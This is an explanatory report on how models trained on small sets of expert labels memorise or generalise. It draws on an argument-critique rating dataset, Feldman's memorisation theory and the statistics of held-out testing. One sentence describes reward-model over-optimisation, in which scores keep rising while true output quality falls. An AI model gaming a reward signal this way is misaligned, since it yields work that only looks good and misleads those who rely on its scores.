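# Memorisation and generalisation in models trained on scarce expert feedback

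## What do memorising and generalising mean when expert feedback is scarce?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples, called training data, instead of following steps that a programmer wrote down. It can produce a right answer by memorising or by generalising, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Memorisation means giving the right output for a case because that case, or a near copy of it, was in the training data. Generalisation means giving the right output for a case that was not in the training data. The difference matters to almost all users, because they have cases that are not among the examples.

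The question gets harder when the examples have to come from experts. Expert feedback means labels, ratings, comparisons or written comments that only a qualified person can supply reliably. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat, so a developer can collect millions of such answers, but only a few people can judge well whether a scan shows early disease or whether a philosophical argument is sound. A project may have just a few hundred items of expert feedback. It has to split its label budget, the number of expert labels it can afford, between training the model and testing it.

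### From labelled examples to a trained model

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the basic set-up with mangoes. A shopper wants to predict from colour and softness alone whether a mango is good. The mangoes the shopper has already eaten are the training sample, and each has a label, good or not good. A learning algorithm takes the sample and returns a model, which here is a function that labels every possible combination of colour and softness, including those not in the sample.

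Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several rounds. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest round, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge general collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a purely pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with Tülu 3 405B, which had further training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B answered in two sentences.

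Fine-tuning is this further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can compute the reward for a maths problem by checking the answer. No such program exists for an essay or an argument, so developers use scores from a reward model, which is another model trained on human judgements, often choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model only approximates how those people would judge. If training against it goes on too long, the result is what researchers call over-optimisation, where the true quality of the outputs starts to fall even while the scores rise.

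### A lookup table, a rule, and two rules together

Suppose a plan to build a town library by the river rests on two equally important reasons: land there is cheap, and most of the town's children live nearby. An expert scores objections to the plan from 0 to 1, based on how much of the case for the plan each one destroys.

| Objection | Expert's rating |
|---|---|
| Price lists and census figures prove both reasons false | 1.0 |
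| Price lists prove that the land is expensive; nothing about the children | 0.5 |
| An estate agent and a teacher give grounds to doubt both reasons, but settle neither | 0.5 |

A lookup table that stores these three texts with their scores has memorised them. It returns the correct score of 0.5 when given the objection about price lists again, but it has no score for a text it hasn't stored, such as an objection to a plan for closing a swimming pool.

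A model might instead learn a rule, for example that an objection counts in proportion to the share of the reasons it attacks. If the swimming-pool plan also rests on two equal reasons and the objection refutes one of them, the rule gives 0.5. No training example mentioned a swimming pool, so this is generalisation. The row about the estate agent and the teacher supports a different rule, that an objection counts in proportion to how far it succeeds against whatever it attacks.

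If only the estate agent objects, the objection attacks half of the case and is half successful, so the right score is half of a half, or 0.25. Either rule by itself gives 0.5, and 0.25 appears nowhere in the expert's ratings. A model that gets this right is doing what the rest of this report calls synthesis, which means generalising by combining learned parts or methods in a way that no training example shows.

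The distinction between memorising and generalising is somewhat blurred in real systems. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that some standard methods, such as k-nearest neighbours, only store examples and look them up. They answer a new case by finding the most similar stored cases, and can be right quite often. The survey also criticises the long-standing loose use of "memorisation" for a variety of phenomena. A more exact measure, the memorisation score, is how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example was in its training set.

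### What one expert label looks like

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, dated September 2025 and put online in July 2026) presents a real collection much like the library example. It covers what the paper calls conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. Nobody has access to the true answers to these questions or to an agreed method for finding them, but people can still make progress through argument. Since experts cannot label the answers, they rate arguments instead. Each item consists of a position text, a critique of that text, and one or more experts' ratings of the critique. The approach assumes that experts can agree on whether an objection succeeds even when they disagree about which position is right.

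The paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The topics include AI safety, decision theory (the study of rational choice), normative ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. The team chose some of these because its best AI judges disagreed about them, which skews the collection towards hard cases.

One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to Critique A, the premise about what Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". According to Critique B, the "ought" is in the other premise, since calling all of her beliefs true includes endorsing her moral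 ones. Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored the two critiques as follows.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
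| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

The two critiques open in nearly the same words and reach the same verdict on the argument, but they differ in one step, which A gets wrong and B gets right. The premise about Dahlia's belief only reports a fact about a person, and someone with no moral views could accept it. Two other raters gave overall scores within 0.05 of Cooper's. Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, gave Critique A 0.9.

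Under the rubric, raters start the overall score from centrality multiplied by strength, the half-of-a-half rule from the library, and then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. But a model could do well without learning this rule. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. Length and style are therefore shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

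The collection has since grown. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls it LMCA and reports 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses a few hundred of the rated critiques to fine-tune a judge model.

### Why there are so few labels

These numbers are tiny for the field. Lambert gives 52,000 prompts for Alpaca, an early public fine-tuning set, and more than a million for recent ones. Developers reach such sizes by having models write most of the data, but they still have to pay experts where models are not more reliable than people.

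In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rating a short position and critique in the argument dataset takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. At the attorneys' rate, each rating would cost about $33 to $100, so $100,000 would be enough to rate between 1,000 and 3,000 items once each. Asking experts for written reasoning as well as a score costs more, because writing good reasoning takes much more effort than scoring someone else's.

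Expert feedback is limited by a shortage of people as well as by money. Lambert describes data vendors who cannot find enough qualified workers, and buyers of mathematics or coding data who must book weeks ahead. The argument dataset had six raters, and Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. At 5 to 15 minutes each, those ratings took roughly 80 to 240 hours, and longer texts take more time. A model trained on this dataset therefore learns mostly what one person thinks of an argument.

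To find out how far other experts differ, between four and six people independently rated about 50 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the results. They were told to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, never because others disagreed. Many of the large gaps between ratings came from different readings of the text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of these gaps to 0.3 or less, which is decent evidence for the team's bet. Three stayed large, including one over a critique of a proposal to move households, by compulsion if necessary, until every district matched the country's ethnic proportions. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live and with whom. Its overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, because the raters could not agree on whether the proposal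 had already taken that objection into account.

Such disagreement limits any score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible ratings would score about 85. A model that reproduced every label exactly would score higher, but only because it also copied the raters' mistakes.

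### Two sets of training examples

A language model fine-tuned on these ratings has learned from a pretraining corpus that contains much of the public internet and from a set of only some hundreds of expert critiques. The complaint that a model "just repeats its training data" can therefore refer to either one, and people who make it do not always say which.

Memorising may mean that the model repeats ratings from fine-tuning and does badly on any critique outside the expert set, or it may mean that the model reproduces something from pretraining. For example, pretraining text is full of discussions of the objection that utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most good, gives the wrong answer in trolley cases, where saving several people means killing one. Those discussions include what philosophers make of the objection. If the model accurately rates a critique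 of this kind that was not in the expert set, it has generalised relative to that set, but it may only have recalled a verdict from the pretraining corpus.

This is a real possibility for the argument dataset. Of its 442 positions, 168 come from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, including a blog post by Oesterheld. The pretraining data may well include these texts and published replies to them, but it is much less likely to include the ratings, because researchers have to request access to the dataset.

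Researchers disagree about how much each set contributes. *LIMA* hypothesises that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use, which would make a small set of examples enough. Lambert rejects this as a general account, because RL on mathematics problems can teach a pretrained model to reason at length and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests. But Lambert also expects light fine-tuning to mostly draw out abilities the pretrained model already has, and fine-tuning on a few hundred ratings is very light. So a sensible starting assumption is that such a model got most of its skill with arguments from pretraining, and that the expert set mainly taught it what these raters count as a good critique.

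### Why a perfect training score settles nothing

Checking a model against its own training examples is cheap, since it uses no new labels. The trouble is that it measures the wrong quantity. Write *h* for the model, *S* for the training sample and *D* for the source from which both the sample and future cases come. The training error is the share of the sample that the model gets wrong, and the true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh case wrong:

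$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|} \qquad\qquad L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,]$$

Here *x* is a case and *y* its correct label. We can compute the training error from the sample, but generalisation concerns the true risk, which we can't compute because *D* is unknown.

In the library example, multiplying the two scores, taking the lower one, adding them and subtracting 1, and using the lookup table all fit the expert's three ratings with zero training error. They differ on the estate agent's lone objection, where multiplying gives 0.25, taking the lower score gives 0.5, adding and subtracting 1 gives 0, and the lookup table gives no answer. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, for any data there are models that fit perfectly but behave differently from each other on cases outside the data.

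*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it hard to take for granted that real networks find the sensible model. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The researchers replaced the true labels with random ones, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "ship" and there was no pattern to learn. They then trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. One of these, a small version of Inception with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78 per cent on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100 per cent in training, but scored 85.75 per cent on the test.

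The result also held on ImageNet, a larger dataset of about a million images in 1,000 categories, where a bigger network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels. If a network from 2016 could memorise that many random labels, a present-day language model with billions of parameters can easily memorise a few hundred expert ratings.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can still do well on new cases, as the Inception network did when trained on true labels. Statisticians traditionally took a perfect training score as a warning of overfitting, where a model follows the accidents of its sample and does worse on new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues review how well the network's kind of success was understood in August 2026. Classical theory guarantees that training error is close to the expected error on new cases only when training chooses from a limited enough range of models, and the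 range for modern networks is too wide for the guarantee to be informative. Newer accounts propose that training favours the simplest of the models that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily towards the level of guessing as the share of random labels grew. The same network had both learned what the true labels had in common and memorised the random ones.

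## Is memorising the opposite of generalising?

For a long time the textbook answer was yes. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reviews this history using the usual example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line misses most of the points slightly but predicts new ones fairly well. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them and so predicts new ones badly. The standard remedy was regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training so that they learn the pattern without fitting the odd examples.

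The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did not fit this picture, since they could memorise a whole training set and still did well on real images. Random forests and AdaBoost, two older methods that combine many simple models, were earlier exceptions. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) points out that they do best on many problems while fitting the training data perfectly.

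### Memorising that does no harm

One explanation is benign overfitting, in which a model learns the general pattern but also stores some exceptions, each of which distorts its predictions only for very similar cases. A judge of objections to the library plan might learn to multiply the two scores and also store one mistaken rating, say 0.9 for an objection worth 0.25. It would then get that objection and close rewordings of it wrong, and all the others right. The blog post describes something similar in language models. When researchers change a well-known brainteaser so that the answer becomes easy, models often still give the answer to the original version.

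Feldman proposes that memorising improves accuracy on new cases, rather than just doing no harm. In the settings where theorists have proved that memorising is harmless, some method that does not memorise does at least as well. Those proofs therefore don't explain why the best image classifiers on many standard datasets memorise so much, typically getting 95 to 100 per cent of the training labels right even where they get only 50 to 80 per cent of new cases right.

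### The memorisation score

To make this claim exact, Feldman defined how much a training method memorises the label of a single example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *A* is the training method, *S* is the training set, *S* with the superscript is the same set without example *i*, and *h* is the trained model. The score is the probability of a correct output when example *i* is in the training set minus the probability when it is not. These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

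The score is easy to compute by hand for a small invented case. We train ten judges on a set of rated critiques and ten more on the same set with one critique left out, then count how many in each group give that critique the expert's rating.

| Critique left out | Correct when trained on it | Correct when not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary objection, like many others in the set | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
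| An objection that turns on an obscure point of law | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 |
| The legal objection again, with a paraphrase of it elsewhere in the set | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. The judges could be copying the rating from the paraphrase, which counts as memorisation, but the score is zero because leaving out one copy makes no difference. Anyone using the score on expert feedback therefore has to find near copies first and leave them out together.

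The average memorisation score, taken over examples and possible training sets, equals the expected gap between accuracy on training cases and accuracy on new ones. If a method gets every training case right and 76 per cent of new cases, its average score is 0.24. A large gap therefore means a lot of memorising, but it doesn't show that the model would have done better on new cases by memorising less.

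### Why refusing to memorise costs accuracy

Feldman treats data as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, against the sky or half hidden in leaves. A few subgroups are common, and a long tail of others are individually rare. A training set will contain exactly one example from many of the subgroups. If the model cannot predict that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to either memorise the label or get it wrong.

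Whether memorising helps depends on how common the subgroup is. If it makes up about 1 in *n* of all cases, where *n* is the number of training examples, more cases like it will probably turn up, and the memorised label will be useful for them. If the subgroup is much rarer, the label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to determine which kind of subgroup it came from.

Suppose a hospital has 300 labelled scans of a disease with many varieties. There are 100 uncommon varieties that each make up 1 in 300 of all cases, and 3,000 very rare varieties that each make up 1 in 30,000. Common varieties account for the rest. On average, about 37 of the uncommon varieties and 30 of the very rare ones will appear in the training set exactly once. The 37 uncommon varieties together make up 37/300 of all cases, so a model that would otherwise get them wrong gains about 12 percentage points of accuracy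 by memorising their labels. Memorising the other 30 labels gains only a tenth of a point. But the training set doesn't show which of the 67 scans belong to the uncommon varieties, so the model has to memorise all 67 to guarantee the 12 points.

Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error. For the examples that appear once, it reads:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong})$$

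$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once among *n* examples. For the scans, τ₁ is about 0.56/300, and 67 times that is again about 12 points.

Feldman's example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples (*n*). The subgroup frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the training examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error. Getting them all wrong would therefore add at least 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, a model that ignored these examples would still get a tenth of them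 right by chance, which reduces the increase to about 7 points. The lowest possible error in this example is about 15 per cent, so not memorising would raise it to around 22 per cent.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- A substantial share of all cases belongs to subgroups with frequencies around 1 in *n*. Without such subgroups the cost is negligible.
- The learner does not know in advance which subgroups are common.
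- For many subgroups, the learner cannot predict the label without having seen an example from that subgroup.
- What the model predicts for one member of a subgroup largely carries over to the others.
- The labels are correct, or at least each given label is more likely to be right than any alternative. Where it is only somewhat more likely, the cost shrinks in proportion.

The assumption about unpredictable labels is the least likely to hold for a pretrained language model. It may be able to rate an objection about an obscure point of law without any expert example of that kind, because its training text covered that law. In that case it can fit the expert's rating without memorising it, so the memorisation score will be low.

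If an expert mislabels one case of a common variety, the other labels reveal the mistake, and memorising it can only hurt. If the mislabelled case is the only one of its kind, the model has nothing to check it against. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise work in this tradition for grouping valid rare cases with errors, even though a developer would want a model to memorise the rare cases and ignore the errors. That seems right, although Feldman argues that the learner often cannot tell them apart. A second expert can sometimes tell whether an unusual label is a mistake.

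### What happened when researchers removed the memorised examples

The theorem concerns an abstract model of data, so even if true, it might not apply to real networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested it on image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70 per cent of the training images. For each image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This let them estimate the scores without the millions of training runs needed to leave out one image at a time.

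About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. They were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction Feldman predicted. On the classical view, removing the high-scoring images should have done little harm and might even have helped.

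The results on CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence because they show which test images benefited from memorisation. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, of which 774 were paired with only one training image. They then retrained the network without the training images in these pairs.

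| | Full training set | Without the paired training images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| Accuracy on the 888 affected test images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The affected images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the memorised images helped with test images that resembled them and made almost no difference to the rest of the test set, largely as the theory predicts.

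Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, which CIFAR-100 contains in large numbers. The test image was then effectively in the training set, so getting it right was memorisation too. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar things without coming from the same series. Getting a test image right by memorising a merely similar one is a limited form of generalisation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

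### How much room does a model have?

A few hundred expert ratings take up little of a modern model's storage capacity, and we can estimate how little. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small language models in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. They trained the models on strings of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, and picked each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each string carries 704 bits.

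Random strings have no pattern, so a model cannot generalise from one to another and any information it has about them must be stored. If a trained model gives a string the probability *p*, someone with access to the model can encode the string in −log₂ *p* bits, instead of the 704 bits needed without it. The difference is how much the model has stored about that string. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. This is a lower bound, since training does not necessarily find the parameters that would store the most. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

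*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used 343 expert-rated critiques in each main training run, with ratings on a ten-point scale. Each rating carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so all 343 hold at most about 1,140 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 320 parameters could store them. The rate is probably lower for labels than for strings. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter when small models memorised random labels. At that rate, the ratings would need about 1,450 parameters.

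Applying these estimates to the judge is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, whereas the team behind the judge froze a pretrained 27-billion-parameter model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) have since measured such adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest they tried. An adapter of the judge's type on a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold 80 million bits, roughly 70,000 times as much as the ratings contain. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the adapter could still hold about 700 times the information in the ratings.

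But a model with room to memorise may not use it. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. It stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, while its accuracy on new problems rose from 77 to about 95 per cent. Song and Ye trained small models on division in clock arithmetic. Some had more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, yet generalised immediately. This happened when learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than memorising the same number of random labels would have. Larger models memorised faster, so they memorised first and generalised only later, a delay called grokking.

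In Morris and colleagues' experiments with ordinary text, however, models began to generalise only once the data exceeded the models' capacity. If that held everywhere, an adapter trained on 343 ratings would never have to learn anything general. It does not seem to hold for the judge, which already had a pretrained model to build on. Longer training made the judge fit the training ratings almost completely and also reduced its error on held-out critiques.

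### Generalising from facts learned by rote

Feldman and Zhang's networks memorised and generalised in the same training run. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to memorise them over 20 passes. A meaningless token replaced the relation, so the model saw only "Gene Finley", the token and "Cody Ross". They then trained the model for one pass on half of the facts, written as answers to an ordinary question ("Who is Gene Finley's mother?"). Its accuracy on differently worded questions rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

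More rote learning made the second phase work better. For facts about book authors, accuracy on new wordings was 0.35 after three passes of rote learning, 0.89 after six and 0.98 after ten. After ten or more passes, one fact with one question was enough to bring accuracy on new wordings to about 0.75.

This is good evidence that memorised material can support generalisation, but the generalisation was quite limited. The model had memorised all 100 facts in the rote phase, including those left out of the second phase. It learned to give stored answers to a new form of question, and was never tested on people who were not in its training data. It did much worse when it had to combine two facts, for instance to work out where someone's child had studied. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.14 without rote learning to 0.36 after 20 passes, compared with 0.95 when the prompt contained both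 facts.

Expert feedback could work the same way on verdicts a judge stored during pretraining. A few ratings might be enough to teach the judge to give those verdicts on a ten-point scale, without making it any better at judging objections that nobody has discussed.

### Why recall is a poor measure of memorisation

Real ability can also be mistaken for memory. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, argue that common measures overstate memorisation, especially those that count a text as memorised whenever the model can reproduce it. For example, a model that can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has probably just learned to count. The team re-examined texts that earlier researchers had reported as memorised and found that a model could predict most of them from context.

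It is better to compare models trained with and without a text, as the memorisation score does, but Ghosh and colleagues think this can still overstate the effect of training on the text. Suppose a model that never trains on a text reaches an error of 0.8 on it at best, and further training raises this error to 1.2 because the model overfits its other examples. By then, a model that does train on the text has an error of 0.6. Training on the text has halved the error if the baseline is 1.2, but cut it by only a quarter if the baseline is 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the stricter baseline, which is the lowest error the model reaches without training on the text.

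The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. In one experiment with strings from an artificial language, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorised first when measured by recall, but last under both measures that compare training with and without the string. Across 18 language models, however, Ghosh and colleagues found memorisation under every measure. By the time a model had learned a language as well as it was going to, it had partly memorised some of the training strings.

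When a judge returns the expert's rating for a critique in its training set, it may be recalling the rating or working it out. A judge that has memorised some ratings may still rate other critiques well. Memorised examples help or harm mainly on cases that resemble them. It is therefore more useful to know how a model trained on scarce expert feedback handles cases with no near copies in its training data than whether it has memorised some examples.

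## What does a held-out test show, and how does it fail?

The simplest way to find out how a model handles new cases is a held-out test, which means keeping some labelled cases out of training and trying the model on them afterwards. A project with 400 expert-labelled cases might shuffle them, train on 300 and test on the other 100.

People often conclude more from a good result than it supports. If the test cases are drawn at random from the same source *D* as the training sample, and nobody uses them while building the model, the share the model gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of the true risk, meaning that the results of many fresh tests would average out to it. So 80 correct answers out of 100 are evidence that the model would get about 80 per cent of further cases from *D* right, but poor evidence about scans from another hospital's machine or arguments on another topic.

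A model can also do well on a held-out test by using a shortcut instead of a sound method. A judge that rewarded length, one of the shortcuts in the argument dataset, could score well on held-out critiques from the same dataset.

### How large does the test have to be?

A test score depends partly on which cases happened to land in the test. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent test cases right, the standard error, which is the typical size of this accident, is

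$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 80 correct out of 100, the standard error is 4 points. About 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard errors of the true figure, so the uncertainty is about 8 points either way, and the true figure could easily be 73 or 87. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $33 to $100 per rating, which was based on lawyers' pay.

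| Test cases | Uncertainty at 80% correct | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | $3,300–$10,000 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | $13,200–$40,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | $52,800–$160,000 |

Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If one model gets 80 out of 100 and another gets 85 on a different 100, the difference would have to be about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same cases helps, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong then matter. But if there are five such cases and the second model gets all five right, the result could still be chance. With two equally good models, one or the other would get all five right 1 time in 16. Many people who build benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers use to compare models, don't do these calculations. The Oxford Internet Institute's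 *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests in their comparisons.

If a project can't spare 100 labels for testing, it can use cross-validation, which uses every label for both training and testing. With 300 labels, it trains ten models on 270 cases each and tests each model on the 30 cases left out, which gives 300 test answers. These answers measure the performance of the training method rather than that of the final model, which the project trains on all 300 labels. The ten models also share most of their training data, so the formula above somewhat understates the uncertainty in the result.

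A random test can also miss whole kinds of case. If one variety of a disease makes up 1 per cent of scans, the probability that a random test of 250 contains none of it is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The average test contains two or three, which is still too few to judge the model by, since a model that gets only 37 per cent of these scans right has a 5 per cent chance of getting three out of three. The remedy is to choose test cases by subgroup, say 30 of each variety that matters, and report each score separately. An overall score can then be calculated by weighting each variety's score by how common the variety is. Choosing by subgroup only works for varieties that somebody knows about.

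### Cases that belong together

Splitting cases at random into training and test sets makes the test unreliable when several cases concern the same thing. Two scans of one patient show the same bones and scars, and usually have the same diagnosis. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can get the test scan right by recognising the patient.

The argument dataset has the same structure, with about two critiques for each position. Suppose a developer trains on a random 80 per cent of the critiques and tests on the rest. If a position has two critiques and one is in the test set, the other has an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. If it has three, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 96 per cent. The two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia open in nearly the same words, so a model trained on one would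 be tested on a near copy if the other were in the test set.

Developers should therefore split the data by patient or by position, so that everything about one patient or position stays on the same side. Positions from the same book should also stay together, as should a critique and its revision. Developers should also search for near copies that no record links, like the photographs from the same series that Feldman and Zhang found in both the training and test sets of CIFAR-100.

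A test score is also less precise than the number of cases suggests when the cases are related. If there are *m* cases per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the model's success on two cases from the same patient, the variance of the score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the cases were independent. With 100 scans from 20 patients, five each, and ρ at 0.5, that factor is 3. The test is then as precise as one with about 33 independent scans, and the margin of error at 80 per cent correct rises from 8 points to nearly 14.

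### When the labels are noisy

A test compares the model with experts, and the experts may be wrong. Before asking how much that matters, it helps to have a better measure than the share of matching answers. Suppose 95 per cent of scans are benign. A "model" that always answers "benign" is right 95 per cent of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

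Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the two parties answered independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The always-benign model outputs "benign" every time and the expert says it 95 per cent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.95. Since *p*ₒ is also 0.95, kappa is zero.

Now take a model that actually looks at 100 scans:

| | Expert says benign | Expert says malignant |
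|---|---|---|
| Model says benign | 93 | 2 |
| Model says malignant | 2 | 3 |

The model is right on 96 scans out of 100, only one more than the model that ignores the scans. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.055/0.095, or about 0.58, which describes the difference much more fairly than accuracy does. But this kappa is based on only five malignant scans, and if the model had missed one more of them, it would have dropped to 0.42.

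The same measure applies to two experts, and their agreement limits how well a model can appear to do. Suppose two experts each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time (0.81 + 0.01). A model as good as the experts would also match one of them 82 per cent of the time, so a score of 82 per cent is already expert level. A model that is never wrong would score only 90 per cent. A score above 90 per cent is a sign that the model has learned this particular expert's mistakes.

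Agreement between experts is a rough ceiling on a model's test score, though a model better than the experts can exceed it by a limited amount. Collecting more labels per case can make the test labels more accurate. If three experts are each right 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 97 per cent of the time. But agreement can be misleadingly high, because experts with the same training often make the same mistakes.

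Whether a second label for each case is worth the money depends on what the test is for. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Moritz Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that collecting just one label per case is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable. Suppose 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. A model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent then scores 74, and one with 85 scores 78. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher, and the money saved on second labels pays for more cases. A hospital that needs to know the true accuracy has to have at least some cases labelled twice, or it can't tell how noisy the labels are.

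### Using the same test again and again

A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate only if nobody used it to build the model. Developers rarely train on test cases deliberately, but they do try a variant, check the test score, change something and check again. Each check makes their choice of model depend a little more on the test.

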